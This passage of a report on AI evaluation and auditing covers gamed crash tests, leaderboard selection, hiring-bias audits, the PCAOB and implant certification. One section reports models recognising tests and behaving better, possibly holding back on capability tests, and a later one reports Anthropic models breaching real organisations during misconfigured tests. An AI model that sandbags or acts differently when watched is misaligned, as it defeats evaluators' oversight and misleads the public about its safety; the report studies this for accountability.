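No study of AI evaluation is comparable to those of drug or patent review, so harm from throughput targets is expected but not yet shown. So far there are only counts of evaluations. The US centre, for example, had completed more than 40 by May 2026, but few are public, so outsiders can't see how long each took. A three-day check and a three-month investigation could each add one to the total. If Congress used the total to set the centre's budget, the centre would have a reason to do more three-day checks.

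China publishes the largest counts. Companies must file public generative AI services, such as chatbots, with the authorities if the services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), companies completed 446 filings in 2025, bringing the total to 748. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) gives a total of 796 by the end of February 2026. Its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists another 72 for March and April, which makes 868 in all.

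Local offices separately register applications that use a model already on file. They had registered 481 by the end of February and added 49 in the next two months. This division of work lets the national regulator concentrate on the underlying models, but an application can reach the public without the review that the models receive.

In China, a filing works much like a permission. The authorities may take down a public service that hasn't completed one, particularly if it has many users or produces illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). By the reasoning in the invented example, hasty reviews would therefore matter more in China than in the US or the UK.

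China's national cybersecurity standards committee set numerical pass marks in technical requirements published in February 2024. A company must give the model at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. Without the 5% ceiling, a company could pass the refusal test with a model that refused everything. Measuring both kinds of error avoids part of the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, although developers still have less reason to work on dangers that the questions don't cover.

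The Chinese totals don't include how many services failed, how long officials spent on each, or how often a filed service later caused harm. The growth may simply reflect the number of companies launching chatbots. It isn't evidence that officials are approving services without proper scrutiny or that the services are safe.

Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 are easier to misread. The standard, published in December 2023, covers how a company manages AI. KPMG (2025) describes the required management system as a set of policies, processes and controls, for example to define who is responsible for AI and to identify risks. A certificate therefore shows that an auditor found this system in order, but not that anyone tested a particular model for biological uplift.

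In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced a certificate covering four of its AI services. A year later, it reported that its first follow-up audit had produced no findings. That could be because its controls are excellent or because the auditor was lenient, and the announcement alone doesn't show which. Boston Consulting Group claimed in January 2026 to be among the first hundred organisations certified worldwide, so apparently few had been certified by then. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets out what certifiers need to show about their competence and consistency.

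As the number of certificates grows, certifiers will have a reason to favour speed, because the client usually pays and a certifier that finishes one audit sooner can start the next. Most companies can sell AI without a certificate, so a carelessly issued one would not by itself let a dangerous product onto the market. That changes if large customers start to require certificates, since suppliers without one would lose the sale.

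ISO has published an annual count of valid certificates for some of its management standards since 1993. Companies that fail their audits do not appear in the count. If certifiers also had to publish how many applicants they refused and how many days they spent on each audit, buyers could distinguish a certifier that had refused 30 of its last 200 applicants from one that had refused none.

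## Why do evaluators test what is easy to test, and what does a pass show?

Even a strict evaluator with plenty of time can issue a misleading pass, because a test rarely measures the thing the standard is for. In the weapons example, the standard is meant to limit how many people could make a biological weapon, but neither the question set nor the trial with novices measures that number. Researchers use "validity" to mean how well a test result supports the conclusion people draw from it.

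An easy test saves time and money, and it gives much the same result when repeated, so a developer will find it hard to dispute. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become more variable as evaluators move from a model on its own to a system built around it, and then to several AI agents working together. The most consistent results are therefore about a model on its own, which is not how most people use one.

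How reassuring a pass is depends on how often dangerous models also pass. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous and that every safe model passes. If half of the dangerous models also pass, about 5% of the models that pass are dangerous, so a pass roughly halves the risk. If 90% of the dangerous models pass, the figure is about 9%, so a pass barely lowers the risk. The share of dangerous models that pass can rise even if the questions stay the same, because the test may cover only a convenient part of the danger, developers may fit their models to it, or models may behave better while someone is testing them.

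### Cars strengthened on one side

Since 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has crashed cars into a barrier that catches only the outer quarter of the front. These crashes are hard on a car because they miss the main structure at the front. The institute ran the test on the driver's side because a car on the road always has a driver but not always a passenger. Manufacturers strengthened 97 models in response, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good".

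In 2016 the institute repeated the test at the same 40 mph on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reported that only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating there. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door opened, so a passenger could have been thrown out.

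Once engineers removed the bumper covers, the driver's and passenger's sides of two of the SUVs looked different. Two others, the Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5, looked the same on both sides but still protected the passenger much less well than the driver. Their makers had probably used stronger material or added a few millimetres of metal on the driver's side only, a difference that a visual inspection would miss.

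The institute also crashed two of the vehicles, including the RAV4, in an older test that strikes 40% of the vehicle's front. Both did well on the passenger's side. Safety bodies in countries that drive on the left also run the older test, with the driver on the right, so manufacturers who sell worldwide had a reason to protect both sides. Only the American institute ran the newer test. This comparison is strong evidence that carmakers were building for the test, although it covers only two vehicles.

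The carmakers hadn't cheated. David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said the institute had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that brought improvements to more vehicles sooner. The good ratings were accurate for drivers, who were better protected, but it would have been a mistake to read them as ratings of the whole front seat. Some of the difference between the driver's and passenger's sides had innocent causes. In the Tucson and the Honda CR-V it was small enough to be normal variation between crashes, and the brackets that hold the steering wheel and pedals may stiffen the driver's side of any car. PropertyCasualty360's *Here are the safest vehicles on the road for 2018* (2017) reported that the institute later made passenger protection a condition of its top award.

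The weapons standard that omitted photographs could have the same effect. A developer might train its model to refuse only written requests, and the model would legitimately pass, but the public would be no better protected against users who submit photographs.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

AI developers can also fit a model to a test by taking it repeatedly. The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models using visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. It is not a safety test, but the industry and the press follow its rankings closely, so developers badly want to do well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers.

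"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many model versions in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models. Nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

The highest of several scores tends to overstate how good a model is, even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer that tried ten versions gained about 100 points. The same thing can happen with a safety test. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits ten slightly different versions, and the luck is independent each time, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. With 27 versions, the chance is 94%. Anyone who sees only the pass will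 assume there was one attempt.

Trying many versions is also ordinary engineering, and customers gain if the developer sells the best one. The problem is that outsiders can't see the discarded scores. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions a developer can test, perhaps to three at a time.

The researchers also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which includes what visitors typed. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, and its win rate on a related set of requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret such gains as models adapting to the site in particular, though a model that answers Arena visitors better may also be better for other users. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose own models compete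 on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and it matters more for their interpretation of the data than for their count of Meta's private versions.

Evaluators can make fitting harder by hiding their questions, as Scale AI did with its chemistry set. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, has tried a stricter arrangement with Google. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google can't see the evaluator's prompts even while its own model is answering them. Three Google DeepMind employees wrote that this guarantee will matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by governments. Even when the questions are hidden, a developer that can submit many versions and see each score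 can keep the one that scored highest by luck, so an evaluator also needs to report how many versions it tested.

### Models that recognise a test

A system can also distort a test by behaving differently while it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Engineers had to write that software, but an AI model could learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Its training text includes descriptions of how people test AI, and it may recognise an artificial scenario because the scenario is too tidy.

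Evaluators told NPR they worry that models may notice a test and change their behaviour to pass. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, had warned that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, which would make test awareness harder to detect.

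Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 chances to do something forbidden, and it never does. By a common statistical rule, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. But if the model recognised 240 of the 300 as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one, only the other 60 trials are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 5%. If it recognised all 300, the evaluator has learned nothing about how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

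The evaluator usually won't know how many trials the model recognised as tests, since a model could notice a test without mentioning it. But noticing a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and the evaluator can partly check whether it did by comparing the trials in which the model mentioned a test with the rest. The evaluator can also make the trials look more like ordinary work, for example by using tasks that real users have set.

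When a model recognizes that it is being tested, reassuring results are weakened more than alarming ones. A model that correctly explains a dangerous procedure has the knowledge, whether or not it believed it was being tested, but one that fails to explain it may be ignorant or may have held back. A finding of no uplift therefore rests on the assumption that the model tried. Tests of behaviour have a similar but weaker imbalance, because a model that breaks a rule in an obvious test might have treated the test as a game.

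Evaluators are fairly cautious about what their results show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative beyond the test settings. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said it is hard to know at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient, though he still considers them among the best evidence the industry has. Mallen does think there is "pretty strong evidence" that when current systems cheat at a task, they aren't doing it for some long-term goal beyond that task. If Selsam is right, this kind of evidence will get weaker as models improve, except where it comes from situations the models took to be real.

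### When the legal test becomes the whole audit

A legislature that requires audits has another reason to choose something easy to measure, because a legal duty must be definite enough to enforce. One example is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may not use such a tool without a bias audit and notices to candidates. Enforcement began in July 2023.

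*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) explains what the auditor must calculate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the "impact ratio" for women is 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex.

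For tools that give each candidate a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), of the London company Holistic AI, argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

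Missing data can hide a disparity too. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. It also rejects another 50 applicants who didn't state their sex. If they were all women, the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits and found that accounting for such applicants could often bring a tool's ratio below 0.8.

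*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only one type of bias, and only by race and gender, so a tool that screened out disabled or older applicants could still do well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't settle whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole process that uses it. An audit of the tool alone could find the software fair and miss managers who ignore its recommendations for black candidates.

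An auditor can do more than the minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on audits done under the law, adds a review of how the company governs the tool and assesses its risks. But an employer that wants only to comply has little reason to pay for the extra work.

Strictly speaking, there is also nothing to pass, because the law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to act on a disparity that an audit reveals (*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024). According to Gerchick and colleagues, news reports nevertheless said the law made companies prove that their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias. A job applicant who read that and then found an audit on an employer's website would probably think the audit certified the software as fair.

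### Few audits and little enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although more than 98% of them use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may not be covered by the law. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered, so a missing audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

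Selective publication could also explain why the published results look good. An earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues summarise collected 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat groups fairly evenly, but an employer whose audit went badly could also stop using the tool or decide that the law had never covered it, and the public might not see the result. We can't tell from the ratios which explanation is right.

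In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one. A summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post their audits. In effect, the city's inspectors were checking the companies that had already come forward. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC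 Promises Improvements*.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties, argues in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and that badly designed schemes for testing AI could fail in similar ways. They could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. An audit that examined only what the law listed could still protect a company by giving it something to show a court or a journalist after an accident.

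Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the CDT paper, had made a more general point at a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. She said that the choice of measurement affects what counts as a risk and how severe it seems. By that reasoning, a scheme built around biological weapons and cyber attacks could make discrimination look unimportant only because nobody was measuring it. The CDT paper notes that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks, as Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports. The paper also warns of "regulatory moats", requirements that large companies can afford and smaller rivals can't.

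Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools". New York's experience supports her, since neither the auditors' findings nor the city's inspections put much pressure on employers. It doesn't show that audits are useless, because a law that kept the same calculation but added a duty to fix large disparities and a public register of covered tools might have worked much better. Its audits would still have missed disparities by disability and age.

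### How much an auditor takes on trust

A narrow test does less harm if readers know how narrow it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade an audit by how much the auditor had to rely on the company's own claims. The levels rate confidence in the findings, regardless of how good or bad the findings are.

Level 1 is the best of what outside evaluators already do. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on what the company says, and considers risks across the whole company. At levels 3 and 4 the auditor takes still less for granted, and at level 4 it could rule out that the company had deceived it in any way that mattered. Levels 3 and 4 aren't technically or organisationally possible yet. The proposal recommends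 level 1 as a baseline for all advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include a model's internal workings, its training process, the company's records of its decisions, figures on how it allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. Some of this material could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement.

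In the weapons example, a level 1 auditor might test a model with its biological filters on and accept the company's assurance that customers will get the same version. A level 2 auditor might check that assurance against the company's release records and ask staff about who had permission to switch the filters off. A level 4 auditor would need to be able to detect a company that had forged the records and coached the staff. SecureBio's four days with Astra would probably count as level 1 at best. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has some features of level 2, since Apollo can see training data and interview employees, but it covers only four claims, not the company's risks as a whole.

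*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors examine companies as well as models, because a model that is harmless in a test can still be part of something dangerous. A model might refuse every request for help with a weapon while its developer keeps an unfiltered copy on a server that thieves could break into. Harm can also come from a model that the company uses only internally, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. The proposal uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from a test of one part, such as reading a driver-side crash rating as a rating of the whole car.

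Auditors examining a company are again tempted to check whatever is easiest, because written policies are much easier to check than what staff do in the rush before a release. An auditor could confirm that a company has a rule about access to unfiltered models without finding out whether anyone follows it. The proposal warns against a "checkbox exercise" and recommends that auditors choose their own measures and adjust the scope when something unexpected turns up. Staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped to write it, and their organisations would probably get more work if governments or developers adopted it. Its claims about demand for audits therefore need close scrutiny, but the argument for examining companies doesn't depend on who does it.

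Even a thorough audit describes a company at one moment. Developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, so a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when they change. For example, if an auditor cleared a model on the assumption that its biological filters were on, and the developer then loosened them for business customers, the clearance would end that day. The developer would need a new one before it could claim that outsiders had checked the model.

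## Who checks the evaluators?

Stating the conditions behind a finding helps readers only if the auditor did the work properly, and readers usually can't check that. Investors have long had the same problem with company accounts. The United States has had a public inspector of financial auditors since 2002, and that inspector is the obvious model for anyone who wants one for AI evaluators.

### Inspecting the financial auditors

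Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work. At the time, large audit firms reviewed the quality of each other's work, and Deloitte completed a favourable review of Andersen a few weeks after the bankruptcy.

Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The jobs are now divided like this:

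- The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the rules for company accounts.
- Audit firms check the accounts against those rules. The company pays, but a committee of its independent directors chooses the auditor.
- The PCAOB writes the standards for how auditors work, inspects the firms and can discipline them.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's five board members, approves its budget and standards, and can review its findings.

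The PCAOB writes standards and inspects audit firms against them, but it doesn't depend on those firms for money. Listed companies and brokers pay its main fee, $306 million in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026).

The PCAOB inspects the six largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors read the files of some of a firm's audits, mostly risky ones. They record a serious deficiency (a "Part I.A" finding) when the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The accounts may still have been correct, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte.

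The PCAOB publishes these findings, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem. The PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* explains that the chance of keeping criticism private gives firms a reason to improve. An inspector of AI evaluators could use the same incentive, although customers would spend that year relying on an evaluator whose known faults were hidden from them.

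There is some evidence that inspection improves audits. For years, some governments, including China's, kept PCAOB inspectors away from local auditors whose clients had shares listed in the US. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news once inspections had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study measures how many frauds inspections prevented, and the countries that let inspectors in may differ in other ways from those that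 didn't.

### Better audits or a gentler inspector?

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies has fallen quickly.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| The four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
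| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* warns that these rates may not be comparable between firms or years, because inspectors don't choose a representative sample. The center represents audit firms, but the warning is correct.

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the four largest firms improved so much so fast. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that their combined rate for 2025 would have been 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued. He puts the chance that luck explains the fall from 2024 at about 1 in 14,000, but his calculation can't show whether audits got better, inspectors became more lenient, or inspectors picked easier files.

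Kramer suspects that one or more firms persuaded the PCAOB to drop findings, mainly because of the dates on the reports. In 2025 all four firms' reports had the same date. In 2026 the Deloitte and KPMG reports were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. A firm has 30 days to dispute a draft report with the PCAOB. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY partner, and the SEC's chief accountant is also a former EY partner. Kramer says neither body has confirmed that the two officials stood aside from decisions about EY, whose rate fell furthest.

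He admits this is speculation, and there are reasons to doubt it. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Preliminary findings in 2025 had already pointed to improvement before the new board took office. BDO and Grant Thornton improved too, though the PCAOB still faulted a third of their inspected audits. An inspector that favoured only the largest firms might produce the same pattern. The law keeps disputes over drafts secret, so the PCAOB couldn't publicly explain the dates even if there were an innocent explanation. Clients' audit committees may ask the firms what changed between the draft and final reports, and Kramer thinks Congress could ask too.

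People suspect the PCAOB partly because its political overseers have changed it so much. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. PCAOB chair Erica Williams resigned in July 2025 at the request of SEC chairman Paul Atkins, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026). In January 2026 the SEC replaced four of the five board members. It also approved a 9.4% budget cut, with pay cuts of 52% for the chair and 42% for the other members. In CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026), Atkins describes this as a check on the board's authority over audit firms and on "potentially excessive burdens". In August the PCAOB planned to close its office for investors' interests, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

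One board member argued that if rising deficiency rates had justified a bigger budget, falling rates should justify a smaller one (PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*). Under that rule, inspectors would protect their jobs by finding faults, and audit firms could weaken their inspector by getting clean reports, deserved or not.

The PCAOB is still much stronger than any comparable body in AI. Its budget is $362 million, about 36 times that of the US government's AI testing centre, and it had more than 500 inspectors when it debated that budget. In September 2026 it won a federal court case that arose from its disciplinary proceedings, and in November it set up five specialised enforcement units, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

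Logothetis also wants inspectors to focus on each firm's quality control system and to use individual audit files mainly to check how that system works. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, from June 2026, he argues that audit failures usually come from badly designed systems. According to an account he cites, staff at Andersen could know the right accounting answer without the firm ensuring that it was followed.

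His other example, the cable company Adelphia, partly weakens his case. Its auditor's system had flagged the client as risky and assigned a special reviewer, but the reviewer allegedly made no difference. An inspector who looked only at the system would have seen a sensible procedure, and would have had to read the audit file to see that it had failed. Logothetis says file reviews will continue, possibly in greater numbers. But according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), he told an advisory group in April that inspectors would also use firms' own internal assessments to find risky audits. If a firm underestimated a client's risk, inspectors would then be less likely to pick that audit.

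*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Government approval would give the nonprofit legitimacy, but it would also let a government that disliked strict auditing weaken the standards. The SEC has similarly used its control over appointments and funding to reshape the PCAOB within a year.

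### A certifier that never looked at the invoices

Europe's breast implant scandal shows how a certifier can follow its procedures and miss a simple fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and several hundred thousand women received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier and one of the EU's notified bodies, had approved PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the company eight times, always with notice, and never examined the business records or had an implant tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually many ruptures. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it.

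Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company wasn't using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. This is weak protection against careful fraud, because a certifier is unlikely to find such evidence without making those checks.

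The court left compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but decided in another PIP case in 2020 that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In France, a Toulon court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, and a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021. Patients waited more than a decade to learn whether the certifier had been negligent, so liability is a slow way to correct an evaluator.

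The European Commission moved faster. In 2013 it recommended regular unannounced audits of manufacturers and introduced joint assessments, in which officials from the Commission and other countries help to examine a notified body. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. For the highest-risk devices, notified bodies must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials bought matches the number of devices made, a check that might have exposed PIP.

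Under the stricter rules, certifiers lacked the capacity to re-examine all the devices on the market in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many of them to 2027 or 2028.

An AI auditor could borrow the idea of matching quantities. If a developer claims to have tested three versions of a model for biological risk, its computing records should show three sets of tests. The auditor could spot a mismatch without understanding the biology, and finding 27 sets would suggest that the developer had kept only the results it liked.

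### California's register of AI auditors

California has taken a lighter approach than the PCAOB or the EU. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state's scheme without registering. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of what a model can do, such as SecureBio's four-day test of Astra, would probably fall outside the definition.

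To register, an auditor must list its accreditations and the standards it uses, and explain any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. It must also follow these rules on independence:

- It may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship.
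- It may not audit work that it materially designed, built or ran for the client.
- People working on an audit may not seek, discuss or accept a job with the client while the audit lasts.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed an earlier version of the law that would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law has no such waiting period, so an auditor can apply for a job with a client within days of finishing its audit. A year-long ban would have made it harder to recruit auditors, because many of the best jobs in the field are at developers. Without one, auditors who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to annoy it, and it is hard to prove that this affected a report.

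The rule on business relationships is broader, and could matter in a case like Accenture's. If Accenture's work inside Anthropic counted as a covered audit, the state would have to decide whether promoting Anthropic's tools to other firms would reasonably be expected to impair Accenture's independence. That business seems clearly relevant. But the law still lets the client choose and pay its auditor, two practices that the Gujarat experiment removed.

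Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following their profession's standards instead, including those of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and the state's accountancy board handles findings against them. Those standards are detailed and may well be stricter than the new rules. But the PCAOB is replacing the institute's old quality-control standards for auditors of listed companies with one of its own, according to the Federal Register (2024), so California is relying on the profession's rules where the federal system has moved away from them.

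The main weakness is enforcement. The agency may investigate when somebody reports a violation, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. A client that received a lenient audit won't complain, and outsiders may never see the report, because the auditor has to give it only to the client. The most likely source of complaints is therefore the auditor's own staff. The law forbids auditors to silence or punish employees who report violations. A coalition including the industry group TechNet had opposed this protection, saying it duplicated existing law.

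Registered auditors must show their registration number in their advertising. The register must carry a prominent statement that registration isn't an endorsement, but a customer who sees only the advertisement could easily mistake the number for one.

### When the evaluator causes the accident

Whoever checks the evaluators should look for unsafe testing as well as leniency. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Such tests should confine a model to imitation targets. The evaluation firm Irregular was involved in misconfigured tests that let models reach real companies.

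The public learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, about three months after the earliest one. A second evaluator repeating the same test might have repeated the accident. An accreditor could have asked how an evaluator proves that its test network is cut off from the internet, and an inspector could have tried to reach the internet from inside it. When one company supplies the model and another helps run the test, each may assume that the other has checked the network. A contract could name one person to check it before every test, at almost no cost.

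### Who gains from accreditation?

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, is the closest thing to an accreditation rulebook in AI. It adds requirements about AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which already requires certifiers to determine how much time each audit needs. An accreditor using both can refuse a certifier whose auditors know nothing about AI or rush their audits. Neither standard would help the accreditor judge a laboratory that measures biological uplift.

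Companies that sell assurance are among the strongest supporters of more accreditation. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, points out that the White House accord asks developers to bring in outside assessors without saying who qualifies or what independence requires (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses, so it would probably gain customers from such rules. The head of BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, testified in favour of AB 1405. An employee of UL Solutions, a large product certifier, contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

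Their interest doesn't make them wrong. Desai is right that a firm shouldn't judge safety controls it helped to design, and a rule against this would be easy to apply. But accreditation would not have given SecureBio more time with Astra, and TÜV Rheinland had official approval throughout the years it was visiting PIP. A large assurance firm can also spread the cost of accreditation over hundreds of clients, but a nonprofit with a dozen biologists can't. A government could therefore end up with many accredited firms that check paperwork and few that can test a model for biological danger.

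### What each check can catch

| Check | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Missing expertise, declared conflicts, poor procedures | One softened report from a competent evaluator |
| Inspection of files | Conclusions without enough evidence, skipped follow-up | Anything that staff kept out of the file |
| Back-checks | False or careless measurements | Mistakes that both teams make, slanted wording |
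| Published methods | Weak designs, small samples | Whether the evaluator did what it described |
| Liability | Negligence that harmed someone who can prove it | Near misses, harm that nobody can trace |
| Loss of licence | Nothing by itself | Any fault that the other checks haven't found |

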